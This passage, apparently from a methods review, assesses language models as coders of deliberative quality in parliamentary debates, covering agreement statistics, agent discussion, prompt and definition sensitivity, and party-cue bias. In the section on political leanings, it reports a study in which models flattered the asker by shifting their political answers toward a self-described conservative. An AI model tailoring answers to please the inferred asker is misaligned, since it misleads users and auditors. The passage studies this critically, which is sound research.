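Only 14 of the 50 exchanges were good, so a program that always answered "poor" would have been right 72% of the time. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval around GPT-6-luna's 82% accuracy runs from about 69% to 90%, which includes 72%. GPT-6-luna compares better on macro F1, where the program would score only 0.42. The reported accuracy and macro F1 imply that GPT-6-luna found nine of the 14 good exchanges and wrongly marked four of the 36 poor ones as good. That gives a kappa of about 0.54, or moderate agreement.

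Dropping the exchanges on which the two annotators disagreed made the test slightly easier, because any rating of those exchanges would match one annotator and contradict the other. If GPT-6-luna did as well on all the agreed exchanges as on the 50 in the test, it would match a single annotator on about 79% of the full set.

The prompt for these ratings is a bigger problem because it requires a poor rating for any exchange in which two of the three turns are cut off or only a few words long, even when the remaining turn contains a reasoned point. The ratings therefore partly measure how orderly an exchange is, and a codebook that measures the same thing will correlate with them for that reason alone. The raters on both sides of the comparison are also language models, so shared errors can raise the correlation further.

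Codebooks with more agreement did not appear to be more valid. The theory codebook had the highest correlation, 0.66. The codebook from the Hebrew prompt had the highest alpha and the adapted DQI had the lowest, but both had a correlation of 0.59. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they don't support choosing a codebook by its alpha.

The study also found that, for every codebook, an ensemble averaging six models correlated more strongly with GPT-6-luna's ratings than the typical single model did. The gain was largest for the adapted DQI, where single models reached 0.41 to 0.55 and the ensemble 0.59. For the other five codebooks, the best single model did better than the ensemble. An ensemble is thus a reasonable choice for a researcher who doesn't know which model is best, but a researcher with enough human codes to find out may do better with one model.

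### What disagreement between models is good for

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues measured it for each text as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of their 13 models that answered "yes". The value is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. It averaged about 0.08 for texts on which the three human coders agreed, equivalent to one dissenting model on every second text. For texts on which the coders disagreed, it averaged about 0.25, equivalent to roughly two dissenting models per text.

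They recommend that people first code a small random sample, then review the texts on which models disagree and use them to find gaps in the codebook. Researchers who can't check thousands of speeches by hand can use the disagreements to choose which ones to check. This works less well if people and models have trouble with different texts, as with two of the three indicators in Liu's Commons data. It also can't find mistakes that all the models make, so people still have to check some of the unanimous texts.

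### How discussing agents work

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, built a system in which agents copy the routine of a human coding team. In the standard set-up, two copies of GPT-4o go through four steps:

1. **Setting up the coders.** Each agent gets a codebook and a persona. One is Emily Carter, a health communication researcher known for precision, and another is Michael Rodriguez, a sociologist known for empathy.
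2. **Independent coding.** Both agents code the same 20 texts and explain their choices.
3. **Discussion.** Where they disagree, each reads the other's code and reasons, and may revise its own code. They stop when they agree, or after three rounds.
4. **Revising the codebook.** The agents propose changes, such as a new example or a clearer rule, and discuss them. They then use the new version for the next batch.

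In one case, a woman with breast cancer writes about chemotherapy, planned radiation and support from her family. One agent coded only "treatment", while the other added "survivorship". After three rounds they agreed on both codes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on seven tasks, such as identifying who narrates a post about cancer. Average accuracy against expert labels rose from 0.64 before discussion to 0.72 after it. Most of the gain came from three tasks, and two showed none. Accuracy on the narrator task rose from 0.58 to 0.77, while accuracy on emotions in tweets stayed at 0.91. The datasets contain only 40 to 200 texts each, so a rise from 0.58 to 0.63 on the smallest dataset means that only two more texts were labeled correctly.

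It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the discussion itself. An agent in a discussion codes the text again each time it replies, and a single agent might also improve if it reviewed its own answer several times.

In another version, a human expert joins the agents. Accuracy on the narrator task reached 0.97 when the agents had to follow the expert's instructions during both the discussion and the codebook revision. But the expert may supply the answer, in which case accuracy partly measures how well the agents follow instructions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the expert tells the agents that a passage is about survivorship, the code in dispute.

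### The experiment on temperature and personas

In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues directly compared a single agent with several agents that discuss. They used 579 segments from online maths tutoring and a well-tested codebook with eight codes, such as greeting, instruction and encouragement. They tested six open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

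In each run, two copies of the same model coded a segment and discussed any disagreement. If they couldn't agree, a third copy decided. The researchers set the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave the agents bold, empathetic or balanced personas, in matching or mixed pairs. An earlier version of the study, by Borchers, Balzan and colleagues (2025), includes the prompts. The agents first code the segment, then read what "the previous turn said" and justify any revision.

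A higher temperature made immediate agreement less likely in all six models, and mixed personas delayed agreement in four of them. Neither robustly improved accuracy. After discussion, the agents' final codes matched the human codes in 81.6% to 90.0% of decisions, depending on the model, while a single agent's matched in 85.5% to 89.9%. Only one of the six models did better with discussion, by 0.1 percentage points.

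Borchers and colleagues then made 432 comparisons, one for each combination of model, code, persona group and temperature. After they corrected for the number of tests, 65 comparisons significantly favoured the single agent and five favoured the discussing agents. All five involved the same model and the same code, which marks feedback that guides a student's work.

Percent agreement is a poor measure here too, because most codes are rare. Going by the reported frequencies, a program that never applied any code would match about 92% of the human decisions, more than any model did.

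The discussion transcripts suggest why the agents gained so little. Borchers and colleagues read 900 turns from conversations in which the final code for guiding feedback was correct, and agents gave a reason in only about 80 of those turns. Some agents misreported the codes from the previous turn. In one conversation about the segment "We found them", an agent referred to a question about factors, but the segment contained no such question.

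Using several copies of one model also adds little information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and as a group they did no better than a single agent.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. SCALE's agents ran on a stronger model than most of those in the tutoring study, and they could rewrite a codebook that was still vague in places. The tutoring codebook was already clear, so the agents had less to settle by discussion. Borchers and colleagues suggest that discussion among agents may be more useful for exposing unclear rules than for coding.

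Neither study tests deliberative quality. Agents applying the DQI could still have such discussions, for example over whether "I understand her concern" is praise or only an acknowledgement. If two agents agreed to call it praise and wrote that rule into the codebook, later codes would probably be more consistent. But the rule could also raise the respect scores of thousands of speeches, so a person who knows the theory should decide whether to adopt it.

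## Experiments that change the prompt, the definition or the examples

When two agents write a new rule into a codebook, they change the instructions for coding every later speech. Researchers can measure the effect by having a model code the same texts with both versions of the instructions. If the second version only rewords the first, the scores should stay the same, and any changes are measurement error. If the second version contains a different definition, some scores should change. If none do, the model is probably applying a definition learned in training instead of the one in the instructions.

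### Twenty wordings of one task

For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Jingyuan Liu (2026) wrote 20 wordings of each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational. (This is not the Liu who wrote the Commons thesis.) In the first task, which Liu calls interpretive, a model sorts 500 questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number. In the second, it rates 1,200 claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Liu ran both tasks at a temperature of 0 on two small, older models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

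On the first task, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the wording of the prompt, and Llama's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini scored 81% when the prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected, and 55% when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone who asks the question is expecting.

Liu calls the stability of labels across such wordings inter-prompt reliability, and measures it by the pairwise agreement rate. For wordings $i$ and $j$ and $N$ texts, this is the share of texts that get the same label with both:

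$$\text{PAR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\right]$$

It averaged about 0.71 for GPT-4o mini on the first task, so rewording the prompt changed 29% of the labels.

The PolitiFact ratings look much steadier. Liu measured how close they came to the fact-checkers' ratings, and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.755 and 0.770 with every wording. Liu attributes this to the model's factual knowledge, which anchors its answers, and argues that wording can matter more when a task depends on interpretation.

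This contrast is weaker than it looks, because even uninformative ratings can get a high closeness score. There were 200 claims for each of the six ratings, so a program that rated every claim "half true" would score 0.70, and Llama averaged 0.71. When Liu counted only identical ratings, pairs of wordings matched on 46% to 71% of the claims, which is no better than the average for GPT-4o mini on the interpretive task. Agreement did vary less from pair to pair. But the results don't show that changes in wording don't affect factual tasks, and two tasks are too few to establish a general difference.

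Liu recommends coding each text with several wordings and taking the most common label. For GPT-4o mini on the first task, agreement rose from 0.71 between single wordings to nearly 0.9 between votes of five wordings and 0.95 between votes of ten. Some of this gain may come from overlap, since two random groups of ten from the same 20 wordings share five on average. Voting also multiplies the number of model runs, and it doesn't correct mistakes that the wordings share, just as voting among models doesn't correct mistakes that the models share.

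### Competing definitions

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, compared the effect of a new definition with that of a paraphrase. They gave 25 published definitions of six concepts to Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5. The models marked each text as an instance of the concept, not an instance, or impossible to decide from the text.

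Definition sensitivity is the share of texts whose label changes when one definition replaces another, averaged over all pairs of definitions. The paraphrase floor is the same share for two wordings of one definition. Both are 1 minus the pairwise agreement rate. The table gives the range across the three models, in percent:

| Concept | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 40–47 | 6–12 |
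| Assassination | 40–54 | 12–15 |
| Terrorism | 22–41 | 11–14 |
| Hate speech | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Climate contrarianism | 20–30 | 8–12 |
| Fake news | 14–17 (Sonnet: 61) | 5–10 (Sonnet: 22) |

In every case, a new definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as a paraphrase. Paraphrasing also changed a smaller share of labels than the 29% reported for GPT-4o mini in the study of 20 wordings. This may be because the models are newer or because the prompts differ. Mamaev and colleagues quote full definitions, while the wordings that Jingyuan Liu prints in the main text only name the categories.

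The figures for protest, assassination and terrorism are probably higher than they would be for ordinary news, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases. The figures for hate speech are low because the models found it in at most 3.3% of the texts under any definition, so there were few labels to change.

Changing the definition can have a very large effect on totals. When five definitions of protest were applied to the same 3,249 texts, the share counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72%. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, included labour strikes in its 2021 codebook but had removed them by its 2024 codebook. Gemma counted 68.6% of the texts as protests under the 2021 codebook and 61.3% under the 2024 one. A researcher who changed codebooks partway through a study could mistake this difference for a decline in protest.

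### Whether the model follows the codebook

These results are good evidence that the models use the definitions. When the protest rule became stricter, Gemma changed 264 labels from protest to not protest and 10 the other way. Under the 2024 rules, all three models excluded a picket by striking nurses and cited the new exclusion as the reason.

Models don't apply definitions perfectly. Two definitions of assassination are identical except that the strict one requires the victim to die, so every text that meets it should also meet the broad one. Between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts that a model accepted under the strict definition failed under the broad one. Mamaev and colleagues also cite a test in which He and colleagues attached category names to the wrong definitions. Every method then scored below 0.20 on weighted F1, which suggests that models rely heavily on what a category's name usually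 means.

Some of the DQI's rules conflict with ordinary usage, so researchers can use them to check whether a model is applying the DQI's definition of a term or the everyday one. For example, a speech that insults night workers twice and praises them once gets the top code for respect for groups. A model that gives the speech a 0 is probably following the everyday meaning of "respect".

### Two wordings of the top score for counterarguments

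In Feiyang Liu's Commons thesis, a speaker gets the top score of 2 for counterarguments by engaging with the substance of an opponent's reasons. Here are two ways to put that into a prompt:

- **Wording A:** Give a 2 if the speaker responds to the reasons someone might have for opposing the proposal.
- **Wording B:** Give a 2 if the speaker sets out an opponent's position and responds to the reasons for it.

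Suppose that a member of the city assembly says this about the charge on cars:

> "The charge will not empty the shops. Most people who buy things in the centre come by bus, and their buses will be quicker with fewer cars on the road."

The member scores a 2 under wording A, because he or she answers the worry that shops will lose customers, but a 0 under wording B, because he or she never states anyone's objection. Both wordings fit the codebook, which doesn't say whether the speaker has to state the opposing view. The thesis's two human coders disagreed in much the same way.

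A and B are different rules, though a researcher could mistake them for paraphrases and treat the different scores as noise. A majority vote over several wordings of each would hide the difference between the rules. When two wordings give different scores, someone should read the affected speeches before averaging the scores.

The original DQI has a third rule, which gives the top score of 3 to speakers who value a counterargument. Under this rule, the member's reply would get a 2 because it treats an anticipated objection neutrally. A speaker who said that the shopkeepers had a fair point and then changed the subject would get a 3, but would not get the top score under A or B. Because the three rules define the top score differently, a model that gave it to the same speeches under all three would not be following the codebook.

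No study has tested different wordings of the codebook across the whole DQI, so it is unknown how much rewording alone would change the scores. Bosley varied the number of examples and found that the first few helped most. Shizgal and colleagues compared codebooks with different categories, and Li and colleagues repeated their scoring with different random seeds.

### Examples, stated reasons and several indicators at once

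Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, tested three additions to a bare list of labels: descriptions of the labels, short notes on how to handle particular cases, and scored examples. They ran all eight combinations with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models sorted the titles of congressional bills by policy topic and marked survey answers as emotional or neutral. Most of the gain came from adding one of the three. Adding more usually helped a little, but sometimes made the results worse.

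The notes can correct how a model applies a category. The codebook for bills puts abortion under civil rights, but the models often labelled it as health, so Gunes and colleagues added a note about it. For the survey answers, the note instead encouraged the model to approximate the distribution of labels that experts would expect. This may raise accuracy, but it is risky when the aim is to measure how common something is. If the model's estimate is that experts would expect 10% of speeches to be disrespectful, it may label about 10% that way to match, even if the true share is different.

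Written reasons let people check a score, as *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) points out. In the Commons thesis, the written reason matched the score in 88.5% of nearly 12,000 answers checked automatically, and a hand check of 50 answers found no real contradictions. These checks show that the reasons are usually consistent with the scores, but not that writing reasons makes the scores more accurate. Testing that requires running the same prompt with and without the request for reasons.

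Scoring the thesis's three indicators together instead of one at a time would have cut its 12,000 model calls to about 4,000. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested coding several variables in one prompt with eight models and 3,962 tweets that people had coded. For seven of the models, coding up to ten variables together changed accuracy by no more than 2.2 percentage points. With 25 variables, those seven lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and the eighth lost 15.5. A four-variable prompt padded with filler text to the same length did as well as the short one, so the loss came from the number of judgments.

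The DQI's seven indicators are within the safe range, but tweets are shorter than speeches and their labels are simpler than the DQI's. Average accuracy also can't show whether one judgment influences another. If a model gives a speech's reasons a lower score because the speech is rude, the indicators will correlate more than they should. This would mislead researchers who rely on that correlation to justify adding the indicators into a single score.

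Pipal and colleagues also put many tweets into one prompt. Six of the eight models lost less than two points with 100 tweets at a time, and this saved over 80% of the cost. But when Mamaev and colleagues had Sonnet code up to 50 texts at a time for fake news, with one wording it marked every text in four of the twelve batches as undecidable and every other text as not fake news. When they ran one of those four batches again, all 50 labels changed. Sonnet's high figures in the table above are therefore weak evidence of how it codes single texts.

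### Harder tasks and the choice of model

In *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) varied the model and the task instead of the prompt. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B with two much smaller programs on German news texts. One, SetFit, learns from hand-coded examples, and the other needs no training on the task.

| Task | Agreement among people (alpha) | Three language models (kappa) | SetFit (kappa) | Small untrained model (kappa) |
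|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text political? | 0.83 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Does it concern a given issue? | 0.80–0.99 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Does it support or oppose a climate policy or protest movement? | 0.54–0.62 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The large models were clearly better only on the third task, which people also found hardest. SetFit had few examples to learn from on that task, because the whole dataset contained only 264 passages. But the small untrained model did badly too, so a lack of examples can't be the only reason. The columns for people and models aren't directly comparable, because the first two tasks include only texts on which the human coders agreed, and the third uses their majority vote.

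Judging a speaker's reasons is closer to the third task than to the first, so a large model is the sensible choice for the DQI. But large models can still give very different scores to the same debates. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6-sol gave debates it had written an average of 2.75 out of 3 for level of justification, while two models from other companies gave them 1.95.

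### Picking the best of many prompts

Since wording matters, researchers naturally try several prompts and keep the one that agrees best with human codes. The agreement they then report is too high. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 50 speeches, and each prompt would match the human codes 70% of the time in the long run. The standard error of each result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

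The best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the best prompt appears to match on about 82% of speeches. Real prompts produce many of the same mistakes because they are tested on the same speeches, so the overestimate is smaller. If their results correlate at 0.5, the best prompt appears to match on about 79%, although it is no better than the others.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of speeches and measure its agreement on another that nobody has used to make choices. Shizgal and colleagues did this for the model that rated exchanges in the Knesset. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) does the same for revisions of a codebook, with 573 texts for development and a separate sample for validation. Researchers who change the prompt again after seeing the test results need a new test set.

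Revising prompts works less well without any human codes to check against. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people revised their prompts for four or more rounds with no correct labels, and only nine improved the model's accuracy.

Researchers who use a separate test set can still choose a prompt because they like the political finding it produces. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how often this could work. Even with only the seven best models, there was about a 70% chance that some combination of model and prompt would produce a false positive, and a 68% chance that one would hide a real effect. The paper recommends registering all the combinations in advance and reporting all the results.

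The test set also has to contain enough examples of the rare codes. A random test set of 50 speeches from the original Commons debate would contain only four or five in which both coders found a counterargument. That is too few to tell a good prompt for this indicator from a bad one.

Even with a large test set, researchers can't determine whether wording A or B is better. Tuning a prompt to Feiyang Liu's codes will probably produce something like A, while tuning it to the collaborator's codes will probably produce something like B. Each prompt could then do well on new speeches coded by the person whose codes were used to tune it.

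## Experiments on ideological bias in the labels

Parliamentary transcripts print each speaker's name, so a prompt that contains a debate usually reveals which party is talking. A model may then score the same words differently for different parties, which is a party-cue effect. It may also make more mistakes on one side's texts even if the prompt names nobody, which is differential error. Both are coding biases. Many researchers have studied whether models lean left or right when they answer political questions. Evidence of such a leaning doesn't prove either coding bias, because the model may still score speeches fairly.

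### Political leanings

Most studies find that models lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites many of them, including work in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) questions this consensus, partly because political neutrality has no clear definition, so a model's deviation from it can't be measured. Bias in coding is easier to define, because a party label doesn't change the reasons given in a speech and so shouldn't change its score for level of justification.

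A model's political leaning also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered political questions from different askers. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, GPT-5's average ideology score moved from −1.07, left of centre, to +0.47, right of centre. Four of the other five models also crossed the midpoint. Claiming to be a university researcher made little difference. A left-right score from a questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how a model will apply a codebook.

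A shared leaning could still affect ratings without anyone noticing. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three model judges placed texts on a scale from left (positive) to right (negative). They gave a left-leaning text an average of 50, a right-leaning one −62 and a balanced one 16, so the balanced text was rated much closer to the left-leaning one. There was only one text of each kind, so the texts rather than the judges could explain this result. But the judges agreed closely, and averaging their ratings would not have removed any leaning they shared. Similarly, agreement among the six models that Shizgal and colleagues used can't reveal a leaning that all six share.

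### Party labels and human coders

Human coders are also susceptible to party cues. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party labels and randomly assigned each statement one of four party labels or no label, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Coders marked each statement as positive about immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear. Because the labels were assigned at random, they must be the cause of any systematic differences in how coders marked statements with different labels.

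Coders judged statements with the Greens' label more positively and statements with the label of the populist radical right Freedom Party (FPÖ) more negatively. The labels of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) had no detectable effect. Coders seemed to rely on the labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

A coder who wants to know a party's position can reasonably use the party label, because "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means one thing from the Greens and another from the Freedom Party. The label is much less relevant to whether a statement gives a reason. Party-cue experiments on immigration therefore suggest that DQI scores could be biased too, but they don't measure how biased those scores are.

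### The same experiment with models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which are now old. Each model coded every statement without a label and with each of the four labels, ten times at a temperature of 0. They took the most common answer and estimated the effect of the labels with an ordered logistic regression, here in its fullest form:

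$$\log\frac{P(y > c)}{P(y \le c)} = \beta_{\text{label}} + u_{\text{statement}} + v_{\text{coder}} - \tau_c$$

The codes $y$ run from negative through neutral to positive, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold between two neighbouring codes. A positive $\beta$ means the label raises the odds of a more positive code. For example, the human coefficient of 1.06 for the Greens multiplies those odds by $e^{1.06}$, or about 2.9.

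| Label | People: β | Models: β | Models: "positive" (points) | Models: "neutral" (points) | Models: "negative" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03 | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 | −2.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The last three columns show how a label changes the probability of each code compared with no label. They come from a simpler regression without statement effects, and the figures for the People's Party follow from its coefficients. (The abstract of the human study describes the Freedom Party's effect the other way round, but the coefficient reproduced from the original data is clearly negative.)

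*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), an earlier draft, reports that the Greens label raises the probability of a positive code by 45.6 percentage points for models and 22 for people. The 45.6 is much higher than the 13.9 in the table because it is for a middling statement, which the models would otherwise code as neutral about 77% of the time. The 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including those so clear that a label hardly matters. Comparing the 22 with the 13.9 would be misleading, because the 22 comes from the same kind of regression as the 45.6.

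Even the comparison of 22 with 45.6 may exaggerate how much more biased the models are. Ordered logistic regression measures a label's effect relative to the random variation in the codes. People probably make more random errors than models at a temperature of 0, so the same bias would produce a smaller coefficient for people.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models, unlike people, are also biased when the party is a centre party. Their evidence for this is good for the Social Democrats but weak for the People's Party. The human coefficient for the People's Party has a standard error of 0.20, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.30, which includes the models' coefficient of −0.37. People may therefore have the same bias, and the human study may have been too small to detect it.

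The models also differed. With the Freedom Party label, the two OpenAI models were 25 to 27 points more likely than people to code a statement as negative. The Llama models responded more strongly to the Greens and People's Party labels. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' label and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's.

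Much of the effect came from statements that a model had coded as neutral when they had no label. With the Social Democrats' label added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral codes to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed similar shares of neutral codes in both directions, which looks more like noise.

Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect, but it largely disappeared on less divisive issues. Across 200 statements on such issues from Austrian debates and press releases, the models' labels showed no systematic differences between the parties. The bias therefore seems to depend on each party having a well-known position on the issue, as is the case with immigration.

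Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, found that models also overreact to partisan content in American news. On a scale from 0 (left) to 2 (right), more favourable coverage of Donald Trump moved experts' ideology labels to the right by about 0.14. It moved Llama's labels by 0.32 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.26, though fine-tuning reduced GPT-4o mini's shift to 0.16. The interval around the experts' estimate extends to 0.27, so only Llama's shift is clearly outside it.

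### Politicians' names and authors' nationalities

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, studied a task closer to coding respect. Seven models judged whether sentences from European news were positive, neutral or negative about the person named in them. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences in six languages. They used only sentences that a new name would not make false or ungrammatical, so the name should not have changed the answer.

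They measured inconsistency as the average entropy of the answers. If $p_{ik}$ is the share of names for which sentence *i* gets label *k*, and there are $m$ sentences, then

$$IC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_k p_{ik}\log p_{ik}$$

$IC$ is 0 if names never change a label, and it was above 0 for all 42 combinations of model and language. Entropy doesn't show whether a name makes labels more positive or more negative, so Elbouanani and colleagues also compared average sentiment by party family. Models gave more positive labels to sentences naming left, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negative labels to those naming right and far-right politicians. The larger Llama and Qwen models showed this bias more strongly than the smaller ones, so greater capability doesn't necessarily reduce it. Using invented names made the labels more consistent, but not fully consistent.

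In the DQI, these names correspond to the people a speaker talks about. A model might therefore detect disrespect toward one party's politicians more readily than toward another's, regardless of who is speaking.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) of the University of Zurich varied the claimed author instead. They asked o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral to rate their agreement with 4,800 statements that the same four models had written on 24 topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, one with no author named and nine with a claimed author, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another model.

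When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of rating and writing models. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average by about 6 points. On international politics, the drop was 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 5 points wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese author. Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American.

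The Austrian labels shifted readings of vague statements toward what the party would be expected to mean. In these two examples, the statements were clear, and the models rated them lower because such an author would not be expected to say them. If models did this when scoring debates, they would mark down speakers who break with their party, which deliberative theorists want them to do when the other side has the better argument. But the ratings measure agreement, so they don't show that the models would also score the reasoning lower, and the labels in these examples gave the author's nationality rather than party.

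### Errors on one side's texts

Differential error is harder to test, because texts from two political camps may also differ in difficulty. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) had seven models classify the stance of political statements from three datasets, using four kinds of prompt. Accuracy differed significantly between politically oriented tasks, mainly because of the dataset, while models and prompts performed similarly. The models may share a bias, or some datasets may have harder texts or noisier human labels. Accuracy was also lower when the target of a statement was ambiguous. Models could therefore make more coding errors on a party whose speakers criticise people indirectly, even without any bias against that party.

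Another possible cause is social-desirability bias, the tendency to prefer an acceptable answer to an accurate one. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models for this bias on six tasks using tweets. Of the tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but Zephyr put the share at 27.9% and Mistral and Qwen at 43.9%. All three overused the neutral label. If most opponents of abortion belong to one party, this error makes that party look less opposed than it is. It doesn't prove a bias against conservatives, though. Opposing tweets outnumbered supporting ones four to one, so a model that wrongly labeled both kinds as neutral at the same rate would also mislabel mostly opposing tweets.

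With insults and hate speech, the models erred in opposite directions. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, while Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless tweets in the hate-speech task as hateful. Zephyr's total for hate speech was exactly right, at 43% of tweets, because two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others:

$$0.43 \times (1 - 0.316) + 0.57 \times 0.239 \approx 0.43$$

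If the missed tweets came mostly from one party and the false alarms from another, a comparison of the parties would be wrong even though the total was right. None of the four prompts corrected these errors across the models, and a prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion to 37.1%. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the errors may not be the same size in current models.

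Errors can also arise before scoring. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that model summaries of European Parliament debates included more of what some left-of-centre parties had said, especially when Claude models wrote them. An agent pipeline that extracts or summarises passages before scoring them could omit one side's reasons in the same way.

Agreement with human codes doesn't rule out ideological bias in a model, since the codes may have the same bias. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024), a classifier trained on expert labels was biased toward well-known politicians, and a substantial part of that bias came from the experts.

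### Evidence that disagreement matters more

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found little sign that models favour one social group's judgments. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label online comments for toxicity or offensiveness and emails for politeness, and compared the labels with those of individual annotators. The amount of disagreement among annotators about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model's label matched a given annotator's. Gender, race and education made little difference, and their effects varied in direction. The models' labels were closer to those of white annotators on offensiveness, for example, but closer to those of non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets.

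Disagreement among annotators would predict mismatches with the model's labels even if the model were biased. If annotators split evenly between two labels, either label matches only half of them, whereas if nine in ten agree, a label can match 90%. The small and inconsistent demographic differences are better evidence, and they count against the idea that models simply reproduce one group's views. But Brown and colleagues didn't test annotators' party, and they compared groups of annotators, whereas a party-cue effect concerns how a model treats different speakers.

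The two sets of findings are compatible. In the Austrian experiments, both people and models relied on party labels most when a statement was unclear. Coders also tend to disagree on such statements, so party labels may have the most effect on the texts that are hardest to code.

### No test yet for justification, respect or civility

No published study appears to have tested whether current models score justification, respect or civility differently depending on the speaker's party. The experiments above concern stance, sentiment and agreement. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored simulated debates on parts of the DQI. They agreed fairly well on respect, with a weighted kappa of 0.66, but this agreement can't show whether both models share a bias.

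Such a bias would matter in studies like *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026), which used language models to identify incivility toward the other party. If a model detects insults from one side more easily, that side will look less civil than it is.

Respect is probably the part of the DQI most vulnerable to bias, because coders often have to decide whether a remark is sarcastic. A party label could also affect scores for level of justification, because a model might more readily fill in unstated links in an argument from a party whose arguments were common in its training data. Both possibilities need testing.

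### Swapping parties in real speeches

To test for party-cue effects, researchers can give the same speech to a model under different party names:

1. Choose real speeches from several parties, including many on divisive issues.
2. Rewrite phrases that tie a speech to a party, such as "as a Conservative minister", and drop speeches in which a new label would make no sense.
3. Make a version of each speech for every party, one with an invented party and one with no party. For the respect indicators, also vary the party of the person the speaker is answering.
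4. Score each version several times in separate conversations with the same prompt.

If $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$ are the scores of speech *i* with the labels of parties A and B, the average effect of the labels is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^A - s_i^B\right)$$

Both scores are for the same words, so the quality of the speech cancels out of the difference between them. Detecting a small effect still takes many speeches. Suppose label A raises the score by one point in 10% of speeches and lowers it by one point in 5%. The average effect is 0.05, and the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.38. With 200 speeches, the 95% interval is 0.05 ± 0.053, which just includes 0. About 460 speeches are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

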